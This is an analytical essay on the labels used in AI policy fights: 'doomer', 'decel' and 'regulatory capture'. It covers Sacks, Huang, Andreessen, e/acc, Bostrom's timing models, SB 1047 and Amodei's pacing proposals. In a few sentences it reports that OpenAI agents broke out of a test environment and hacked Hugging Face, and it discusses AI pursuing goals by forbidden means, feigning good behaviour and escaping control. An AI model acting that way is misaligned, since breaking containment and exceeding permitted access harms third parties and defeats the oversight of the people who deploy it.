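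Ruby preferred to spell out the view in question, for example as "people who think AI is worth worrying about". Ruby thought the extra length might be an advantage, because it would discourage talk about people but not talk about arguments. For anyone who needed a shorter term, Ruby offered "AI pessimist" and "AI concerned".

Several readers disagreed. One said that people in Berkeley used "doomer" to refer to a real cluster of views. Another used it for a set of beliefs associated with LessWrong and Yudkowsky's institute, and objected that "AI pessimist" describes only one of those beliefs. That term would also include people like Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who are pessimistic about AI for other reasons and fiercely criticize the extinction argument.

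The bluntest reply came from a reader who argued that people who spend tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme will be given a name, and that if they dislike it they should agree on a better one. The reader complained that Yudkowsky had abandoned "AI safety" for "AI notkilleveryoneism", which hardly anyone had adopted. The reader thought this left only inaccurate or rude names, and chose a rude one. Someone else thought the word hardly mattered, because social media would sort people into tribes regardless.

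The argument that "doomer" describes a real cluster of people was sound for Berkeley in 2023, where speakers and listeners mostly knew whom they meant. It is much weaker in Washington, where a congressional aide who hears that "doomers" support a bill can't tell whether its backers expect extinction or just want companies to publish their tests. The complaint that no better term exists is stronger, since people who favour restraint still have no common name. But they have no common programme either, and speakers can usually name the risk estimate or proposal they mean.

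### Sacks and Huang take up the word

On 9 August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, posted on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, where *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces it.

Sacks wrote that doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models scored about the same on benchmarks, and companies kept overtaking one another, which should have been impossible if one of them had taken off. Models were also specializing, some in coding and others in mathematics, whereas doomers had expected a single model that knew everything. He added that AI models were "still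 at zero" in setting their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them heavily and check the output. He granted that all this could change.

By November he was blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Fortune (2025).

Huang used the word more loosely. On the No Priors podcast in January 2026, he said "very well respected people who have painted a doomer narrative" had done a lot of damage. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* quotes him conceding that "a lot of very sensible things are being said" but complaining that 90 percent of the messaging was about doom. TechSpot reports that he called the struggle between hopeful and gloomy accounts of AI one of his main lessons from 2025.

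In March Jensen Huang told Stratechery that he had been surprised by "how deep the doomers were integrated into Washington D.C." (*An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, 2026). He also distinguished people who warn out of sincere concern from people who use rhetoric to scare others. That spring he still said that those who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to help (Ma, 2026).

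By September Huang was more dismissive, telling CBS News there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, sets this beside the warnings of Altman and Amodei. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts it with his earlier answer at the All-In Summit, where Trump telephoned him on stage to call the fear of AI a hoax. Huang did not repeat that word, but said that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science and that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control.

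Some reporters with no stake in the dispute have adopted the label too. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, writes of "AI doomerism" in Fortune's own voice, and Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, does the same with "AI doomers" for Axios. Neither writer uses the word to sneer. Still, "doomer" now meets two of the four tests for a stigma, because both powerful people and uninvolved reporters use it.

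### The failed predictions

"Their track record is literally horrible," Huang told Klein about the doomers. His main example was Geoffrey Hinton's advice, years earlier, to stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. In Huang's fuller version, recorded in *From Jensen Huang*, notes on his appearance on Lex Fridman's podcast, AI did become superhuman at reading scans and every radiology platform now uses it, yet the number of radiologists grew. According to 董's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, a Chinese-language account of the Klein interview, Huang explained that AI let radiologists handle more cases, which raised hospitals' income and their demand for radiologists.

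The example is a good reason to treat Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent with some caution. He was right about the technology but wrong about what society would do with it, and a forecast of societal collapse also depends on what society does. Hinton himself told CNN in August 2026 that figures like his amount to a "wild guess". But the radiology forecast concerned jobs, so its failure is only weak evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence. It is also a reason to doubt confident predictions about work in general, including Huang's own prediction that AI will create jobs.

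Nobody would be around to record a correct forecast of extinction, so the record so far would contain only misses whether the true risk was tiny or large. A few quiet years are still evidence, but how much depends on the forecast. Suppose someone in 2023 put the risk at 10 percent over the next thirty years, spread evenly. The chance of getting through the first three years unharmed would then be 0.9 to the power of one tenth, or about 99 percent. Someone who put the risk at zero would have been certain of the same outcome, so three uneventful years barely favour one forecast over the other. They are much stronger evidence against a forecast that gave even odds of catastrophe by 2026. If the danger grows as AI gets stronger, quiet early years are even weaker evidence about the total risk.

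Sacks's argument avoids this problem because he tested the theory behind the forecast. People who expect disaster because they think one system will race ahead of all the others should lower their estimates of the risk if none does. More than a year later, his post's claims about competition have held up well. No company has pulled far ahead of the rest, and by July 2026 Chinese firms were catching up quickly with OpenAI and Anthropic.

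Sacks's account of what the models could do has held up less well. In March 2026 Huang told Stratechery that all of Nvidia's software engineers used coding agents and that many had not written a line of code "in a while". Later that year OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sacks could fairly answer that the agents had not set their own objective. Huang described the problem as telling software which ways of reaching its goal are off limits. But the worry about superintelligence never required a machine to invent its own goal, because it also applies to a system that pursues an assigned goal by means its makers would have forbidden. Self-improvement has also begun in a weak form, if Amodei is right that AI now speeds up the building of its successors.

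So a take-off with a single winner looks less likely than it once did, which should weaken Yudkowsky's case more than Hinton's or Bengio's, since their concerns don't depend on it. Sacks was reassured by the idea that many competing models would produce a balance of power. A balance of power protects people only if they control at least some of the models, and close competition gives each company a reason to spend less time making sure that they do.

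Huang told Klein that Hinton's 10 percent was "not grounded on science", but the same objection applies to Huang's own estimate of zero, because an exact zero would need stronger evidence than a rough 10 percent. If his estimate applies only to 2030, it is a modest claim that many worried people would nearly accept. But in July he called the end of humanity "complete nonsense" without giving a date.

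### Whether the fear does harm

Huang also argues that the warnings are harmful even if they are well meant. He thinks they discourage investment that would make AI safer, put young people off college and make companies slow to adopt AI. The United States could then fall behind, he says, as Europe did when Americans made better use of its inventions in the last industrial revolution. He told Stratechery that AI's falling popularity in American polls was "a real problem".

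Some of this is plausible. According to the notes on the Fridman interview, Huang believes that alarm about AI kept people out of radiology. If so, Hinton's advice did harm, because hospitals still needed radiologists and students who followed it gave up good careers. Anyone making confident public forecasts about jobs should consider that risk.

The claim about investment is weaker. In the Klein interview, as 董 reports it, Huang himself said that $500 billion in venture capital had gone into AI-native companies in the previous six months, which is hard to reconcile with investors being scared away. Fear may even have attracted money to safety work. On 28 September 2026, after a run of incidents with rogue agents, Nvidia released software for containing AI agents, and one of its vice presidents said it could have stopped the Hugging Face breach, according to Hong. Huang has suggested that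 some talk of doom is meant to win business for the cybersecurity industry, whose customers Nvidia now sells to as well.

Whether the warnings do more harm than good depends on how large the danger is. Losing a radiologist or delaying an investment does harm with no benefit if the danger is close to nothing, but that harm is comparatively small if the danger is anywhere near Hinton's guess. Huang's argument about harm therefore depends on his forecast that the danger is small, and his main evidence for that forecast is the doomers' track record.

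## "Decel" and the argument that delay costs lives

Accelerationists make a blunter version of Huang's complaint about harm. They argue that slowing AI kills people, because the sick will die waiting for cures that a faster industry would have found. They call anyone who would impose that wait a "decel".

The word "decel" comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, he later admitted that the announcement was partly a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum computing engineer who runs the company Extropic. By then the movement's admirers included Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator.

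### The physics and politics of e/acc

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), another pseudonymous founder, set out the doctrine that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from dissipative adaptation, a theory associated with the physicist Jeremy England, which holds that matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture and use up more of it. This might help to explain how life began. Jezos and bayeslord extend the theory to everything since. They argue that intelligence helped organisms find more energy, and that capitalism, which they regard as another form of intelligence, moves resources to whoever uses them best. They conclude that the universe favours larger and smarter civilizations, and that people should follow its "will" by speeding the process up. They feel no particular loyalty to biological life, and expect intelligence to move into machines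 to reach the stars.

Their case against regulation depends little on the physics. They argue that an economy is too complex for officials to predict, so officials govern it with crude models and suppress the varied experiments that would have found something better. Many economists would agree. This is a reasonable argument for letting companies try many uses of AI, but it is weaker for superintelligence, because people have to survive their errors to learn from them.

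The physics gives the programme little support. Even if matter tends towards greater use of energy, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to help. One reader of the *Notes* replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. If the universe favoured smarter civilizations as strongly as Verdon and bayeslord believe, a few regulators could hardly stop them from emerging.

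Many e/acc supporters ignore its cosmology. In Dodds, *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov explains e/acc as the belief that progress creates the wealth to fix the problems it causes. The founders are also less hostile to safety work than they sound in their slogans. Bayeslord called reliability engineering "valuable work", but wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

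The e/acc movement was so loose that it needed opponents to hold it together. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates and went looking for allies, told Dodds he had found no conferences, meetings or foundations. In an informal Twitter poll, e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right. Even the movement's name mocks effective altruism, which tries to do the most good through evidence and reasoning and has long championed AI safety. With "decel", supporters had one word for everyone on the other side. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Émile P. Torres guessed that the word also plays on "incel", which is short for "involuntary celibate" and associated with misogynist forums. The guess seems sound, since Studio Dirt found people also using "safetycels" in 2023.

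### Who counts as a decel

Unlike "doomer," which refers to a forecast, "decel" refers to the effect of a policy, so it can apply to someone with no p(doom) or interest in superintelligence. City A.M.'s *Inside the techno-optimist cult influencing OpenAI’s Sam Altman* applied the word to supporters of AI regulation in general, including President Joe Biden. It also fits AI ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru if they want limits on biased systems. The New Atlantis suggested that e/acc supporters would picture the typical decel as a Big Tech employee who chases promotions instead of making history.

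Someone can also be a doomer without being a decel. Amodei fitted only the "doomer" label until September 2026, when he came out in favour of pacing.

If "decel" applied to everyone who supports policies that slow AI, it would cover many more people than it does. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that limits on chip exports, taxes on data centres and laws against layoffs would all probably slow AI a little, whatever their purpose. Few people would call a senator a decel for wanting to keep chips out of China, so the word must also imply a motive, such as timidity or dislike of progress.

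"Decel" has one advantage over "doomer" in that a rule's defenders can answer it with facts about whether, and by how much, the rule slows AI. But the label doesn't distinguish short delays from long ones, so it applies to both a two-week safety test and a permanent ban.

### The *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*

The best-known statement of the moral charge behind the label appears in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October. Andreessen had already attacked supporters of AI rules in an essay that June. The 5,200-word manifesto celebrates markets and technology and embraces accelerationism by name. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die because someone blocked an AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder".

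Andreessen then listed his enemies, which he said were "not bad people" but bad ideas. He put "existential risk" alongside "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety", the industry's name for work against abuse on its platforms. Many of these ideas, he wrote, derived from communism. He also named "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation", which he called a nihilistic wish for fewer people, less energy and more suffering and death. His closing list of "patron saints" begins with Beff Jezos and bayeslord and also includes Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith.

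Marc Andreessen distinguished bad ideas from bad people, but his use of the word "murder" accused people, since only people can commit it. He also attributed a wish for people to die to those who want AI slowed. Many of them plainly have no such wish, and most who fear extinction want AI slowed so that fewer people die. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that he would have had a powerful case about the risks of slowing innovation if he had stopped at the lives AI could save. The headline of 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* went slightly beyond his words, because he had written about deceleration, not regulation, though many of the rules under discussion would slow AI somewhat.

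### The OpenAI board crisis

A month later, people applied the labels to the firing of Sam Altman. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired him on a video call. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Two days later, the public still did not know exactly why they had done it.

Supporters of e/acc blamed doomers for Sam Altman's firing. Within eight hours Christian Lewis, a young AI entrepreneur, had called it a "doomer terrorist opening salvo". Andreessen posted "E/acc!", as Lichtenberg (2023) reported in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. Andreessen also reposted a thread started by Matt Parlmer, the head of a Michigan company, who told "doomer people" that everybody was now ready to "bounce" them "out of polite sane person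 company". Verdon replied to Parlmer that this had always been the doomers' plan ("Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt.") and urged readers to keep their boards "e/acc-friendly". David Sacks, then a private investor, wanted the directors replaced by "founders and investors who have skin in the game".

These posts mostly used "doomer". The press used the longer form of "decel" when Quillette's *To Accelerate or Decelerate AI* (2023) summarized the more lurid accounts, which blamed effective altruists, "the 'decelerationists'" who regard AGI as an existential risk.

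The board probably didn't fire Altman over existential risk. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that such risk had played little part, and that the directors mainly worried that Altman was gathering power and escaping their supervision. The source was anonymous and close to one side, so the account is not conclusive, but it fits later reports that employees had accused Altman of dishonesty. Some of the directors did have ties to effective altruism, which gave the "decel" label some basis, but it did not explain their decision well.

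Parlmer's post called for people to be shut out of respectable company for their beliefs, which would punish them without rebutting their arguments. Andreessen, whose firm chooses which start-ups to fund, reposted it, giving the demand more weight than an anonymous account could.

### The delay argument, premise by premise

Without the insults, the argument runs like this:

1. AI will save many lives, largely by speeding up medicine.
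2. Slowing AI postpones those gains, and people die in the meantime.
3. The risk of catastrophe is small, or slowing AI would do little to reduce it.
4. Therefore people who slow AI cause deaths for little in return, and deserve blame.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who favours acceleration makes a more careful version of the argument in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*. The writer points out that nearly every story in which AI kills everyone requires an extraordinarily capable AI. An AI that could build the molecular machines in Yudkowsky's scenario could presumably also cure ageing, so anyone who fears superintelligence will find it hard to deny that it could save lives on a huge scale.

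How much a slowdown would delay medical progress depends on which AI is slowed. A commenter on the essay suggested speeding up biological tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing the language models that cause most of the worry. The writer replied that general-purpose agents would do far more for health, because medicine also needs factories, supply chains and supporting industries. On this view, slowing the dangerous AI would also delay most of the health benefits.

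The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, called in July 2026 for superintelligence to be delayed to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the version that Rodriguez and Cox describe, a verified deal between the United States and China still allows the fastest economic change in history, with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. If AI short of superintelligence could change the economy that much, it could probably do a good deal of medical research too, and delaying superintelligence would lead to fewer deaths than people who make the argument against delay assume.

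The main disagreement is over whether delay reduces the risk. The forum writer thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that pausing would not help much anyway. Planes, elevators and anaesthesia did become safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, which supports releasing ordinary AI products. But people are still alive to investigate after a plane crash, while a superintelligence that escaped control might not allow a second attempt. The writer also saw no evidence that models were only pretending to behave well. OpenAI's agents have since hacked Hugging Face, which doesn't prove deception but makes it less safe to assume that models will behave well.

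The argument is weakest where it moves from saying that delay causes deaths to blaming the people who support delay. If postponing a cure is murder, then an investor who funds advertising software instead of drug discovery is a murderer too. People usually treat deaths from slow drug approval as a serious harm and argue about whether the caution is worth it, but they don't normally accuse the officials of killing. Someone who sincerely expects a slowdown to prevent more deaths than it causes may be mistaken, but is trying to save lives, which is what Andreessen says he wants.

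### A worked example

The forum writer accepts that some delays would be worthwhile, so the quarrel is partly about numbers. Take about 60 million deaths a year worldwide, and suppose that advanced AI could prevent half of them. A year's delay then costs 30 million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. The delay therefore saves lives on balance if it cuts the risk by more than 30/82, or about 0.37 percentage points. In general:

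break-even cut in risk = (years of delay × deaths per year × share AI could prevent) ÷ world population

| Share of deaths AI could prevent | One-year delay | Five-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 points | 0.37 points | 0.73 points |
| 50% | 0.37 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 100% | 0.73 points | 3.7 points | 7.3 points |

The median researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5 percent. At that level, a year's delay would have to remove about a fourteenth of the risk to be worthwhile. At 25 percent, the top of Amodei's range, removing less than a sixtieth would be enough. Andreessen puts the risk at zero, so by his estimate no delay could be worthwhile.

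The forum writer's own examples give the same result. The writer would accept a one-year delay to cut the risk by ten percentage points, which would save an expected 820 million lives and lose at most about 60 million. The writer would refuse a ten-year delay to cut it by one point, estimating that such a delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths. At current death rates the figure is closer to 600 million, still far more than the 82 million lives the delay would be expected to save.

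The calculation leaves out a good deal:

- **Future people.** In his essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that extinction would also prevent far more than 10²³ future lives, so that even a minuscule cut in the risk outweighs any delay. The forum writer answers that AIs which destroyed humanity would go on to build a civilization of their own. That answer only works for people who value such a civilization about as much as a human one.
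- **Life-years.** Suppose each prevented death gives an elderly patient ten more years, while extinction takes 40 years from the average person. The break-even for a year's delay then falls to about 0.09 points. If AI instead cured ageing for everyone, extinction would also cost everyone those extra centuries, and the figure would return to roughly 0.37.
- **Uneven benefits.** New treatments tend to reach rich countries first, and people still die of diseases that cheap drugs can cure. Extinction would kill people who were never going to get the medicine.
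- **Rivals who do not slow.** If one country stops while others carry on, fewer cures come late, but the delay also removes less of the risk. It could even raise the risk if the countries that carry on are more careless.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread fear of superintelligent AI, has since made a case against waiting too long to build it. He writes that building it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, since 170,000 people die every day without it.

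His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy if x, the chance that it kills everyone, is below 97 percent, because (1 − x) × 1,400 is then more than 40. If success added only 20 years, the limit would drop to 33 percent.

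The 97 percent figure is startling mainly because the alternative is never. Most advocates of restraint want superintelligence later or under conditions, and for them Bostrom's model of timing is more relevant. The best wait, in years, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (1/40), and m₁ is the yearly chance afterwards (1/1,400). If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, the best wait is about nine years. At 5 percent the formula gives a negative number, so the best choice is to launch at once.

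These short waits depend heavily on the simplifying assumption that everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. That implies about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the number Bostrom cites. The actual number is lower because most people alive are young and won't die for decades. With the actual death rate, the best wait in the 20 percent case grows from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less as the present population ages. The formula can therefore support a long or a short delay, depending on the death rate used.

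In his fuller models, Bostrom expects safety work to speed up sharply once researchers can test the real system. He often finds it best to reach that point quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full release, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Old and sick people gain from speed, while young and healthy people gain from waiting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had earlier found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors should be willing to take bigger risks, which is a reason not to leave the timing to those who stand to gain most.

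The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient chooses his own operation, but launching a superintelligence would impose its risks on 8.2 billion people, including those who had refused.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive now and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote it to argue for acceleration anyway, and a defender replied that its ethical stance might be just one part of a fuller view. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström still called it an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom would hurry AI development now and pause it later, so both accelerationists and people who want AI slowed can object to part of his position.

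### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has tried to take that middle position. He agrees with accelerationists that delaying technology is very harmful, but doubts that the pursuit of profit alone will lead to the right technologies. In late 2023 he proposed speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over them, an approach he called "d/acc". He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that the d can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

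Unlike e/acc, d/acc includes slowing down harmful technology. In a January 2025 post, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) acknowledged that superintelligence might be as little as five years away. Bitcoinist quotes him as writing that "we can't just accelerate the good, we also have to slow down the bad", with regulations that might upset powerful people. In December 2025, however, he opposed Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centres. According to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*, he preferred to build a "pause button" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent if the danger grew.

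Neither label fits him well. He worries about catastrophe but puts his effort into building things, and although he wants the means to stop AI almost completely, he opposes using them now. One segment of his April 2026 podcast debate with Verdon, a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), dealt with whether AI should be slowed down at all.

The difficulty for d/acc is telling good technology from bad. A vaccine is clearly defensive, but an AI agent that finds security holes helps both attackers and defenders. If the forum writer is right that the same general abilities make AI both useful and dangerous, there may be little purely defensive AI to accelerate. Buterin would then have to rely mostly on his pause button, which would also have to work in countries that had never agreed to install it.

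## The charge of regulatory capture

Unlike most people who call someone a doomer or a decel, those who allege regulatory capture often doubt that the people they accuse are sincere. They say big AI companies ask for safety rules because such rules would hold back competitors, and that talk of catastrophe helps win support for the rules.

### Stigler's theory and Yandle's coalition

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic statement of the idea, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, suppress substitute products or fix prices. The public seldom stops this because each person loses so little. If a rule moves $100 million from 100 million customers to five companies, each customer loses a dollar, while each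 company gains $20 million, enough to make lobbying worthwhile.

*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, defines capture more narrowly, as a company taking control of the officials who enforce a law it can't repeal. Its example, which Stigler also used, is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) in 40 years. Stigler's definition also covers rules that an industry itself requested. That broader definition matters more for AI because the United States has no agency that licenses AI models, so companies have had little to take over.

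Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added moral campaigners to the theory in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had support from two groups that never had to meet: Baptists, who thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally and had no legal competition that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers had money at stake in keeping it.

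Yandle's model explains why some laws pass and last. It can't be used to judge whether the Baptists were right about drink, because a bootlegger's profits are the same whether Sunday drinking ruins families or harms nobody.

### Andreessen's version

Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, his essay of 6 June 2023. Three weeks earlier, Sam Altman had told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Andreessen's Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI might destroy humanity. His bootleggers were company heads who would profit if the government approved a small cartel of AI vendors and protected it from start-ups and free software. He added that people whose universities, think tanks or activist groups paid them to spread alarm were probably bootleggers too.

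He warned that the bootleggers tend to win, and gave the banking reforms after 2008 as an example. Reformers wanted no bank to be too big to fail, but the largest banks came out bigger than before.

Andreessen also wrote that identifying these two groups and attacking their motives wasn't enough, and that readers should judge their arguments on the merits. He spent much of the essay on those arguments. People who have made the charge since then have mostly not addressed them.

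The model also applies to Andreessen. His firm owns stakes in the start-ups that he expected the rules to hurt, so he had a financial reason to oppose those rules whether or not AI was dangerous.

### SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, soon tested the charge of regulatory capture. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over catastrophes such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

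Simple capture theory predicts that the leading companies would back such a bill and that smaller ones would fight it. The second prediction was mostly right. Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and many start-up founders opposed the bill, even though almost no start-up would have reached the threshold. But Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, contrary to the first prediction. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and that Congress should handle the matter.

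Anthropic took a middle position. In July it asked for changes to the bill, including removing the state's power to penalize companies before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of them, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been subject to the bill, said after some hesitation that California should probably pass it. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

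A defender of the theory can reply that large companies want a particular kind of rule. SB 1047 threatened them with lawsuits and gave them little protection from newcomers, so they had good commercial reasons to fight it while hoping for a friendlier federal law. That is plausible, and self-interest does explain a lot of the lobbying, but here the interest is in escaping liability. If support for a rule and opposition to it both count as evidence of capture, the theory no longer predicts how a company will behave.

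Anthropic's part is harder to classify. It asked for lighter penalties, which a company trying to burden its rivals with regulation would be unlikely to do. Its requests look more like those of a company that wanted some regulation but at a limited cost to itself.

### The charge enters government

Vice President JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, made the argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. That is a sensible question to ask any lobbyist, but Vance left out the possibility that a rule can benefit both. A ban on unsafe aircraft, for example, benefits passengers and established manufacturers.

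Sacks made a direct accusation eight months later. On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who ran its policy work, published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared people facing AI to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark wrote that people who look at AI find a "real and mysterious creature". He wanted the public to press AI companies for more information on subjects such as jobs and models that misbehave.

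The next day Sacks posted that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Clark called the attack perplexing and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on most things.

Amodei replied on 21 October with a longer statement. He pointed out that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. He also cited SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had endorsed that September. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. This exemption answered the complaint about start-ups better than anything Amodei said about his own intentions, because anyone can check it in the law.

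Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on Microsoft's board, had called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Sacks answered by attacking Hoffman as a funder of legal campaigns against Trump. Neither post helped to settle the charge of regulatory capture, because a well-meaning company can still profit from a bad rule, and Hoffman's politics do not show that he was wrong about Anthropic's character.

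States continued to legislate, and by October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had all passed frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Amodei's two essays

The dispute grew sharper once Amodei asked for a slowdown. In the essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
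- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with attention to how anyone could verify them.

He thought that even an extra year or two, if researchers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger.

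The middle step has a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly could well violate it. Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and that four consumers soon sued the companies.

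Sacks asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down, a challenge that *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported approvingly. The challenge is fair when put to a single company, since Anthropic could delay training its next model without asking anyone. But Amodei was worried about a race, and a company that slows alone may lose the lead to a less careful competitor. To slow together, the companies would need an agreement, which raises the antitrust question.

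*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the Washington Monthly, called the request for an exemption a ruse. How suspicious the request looks depends on what the companies could discuss. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July 2026 to let AI labs share information about threats. Companies don't harm their customers by warning each other about a new cyberattack, but they might by agreeing on when to release better models, even if they have a good reason. A waiver for that kind of agreement would need supervision by someone outside the industry.

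On 30 November Amodei turned from voluntary steps to legislation, outlining five principles for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. Under the speed limits, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

Sacks called this plan obvious regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that it would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that would not work for the many small custom models now spreading through businesses.

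Sacks's accusation combines four claims: that the rules would burden small companies more than large ones, that Anthropic would gain, that Anthropic wants the rules for that reason, and that the public can therefore discount its warnings. The first claim could be true even if the other three are false.

### Costs for small companies

A fixed cost does burden a small company more than a large one. Suppose that writing safety plans and paying auditors costs $2 million a year. That is 10 percent of revenue for a start-up that takes in $20 million, but 0.01 percent for a lab that takes in $20 billion.

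European privacy law provides some evidence that this happens in practice. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology services that more than 27,000 websites used before and after the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in 2018. Within a week, sites had cut their use of these services by 15 percent for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and the market became 17 percent more concentrated, which mostly benefited Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

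Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small companies, and most proposals for frontier AI try to. They usually do it by counting the arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used to train a model.

| Rule | What it covers |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train |
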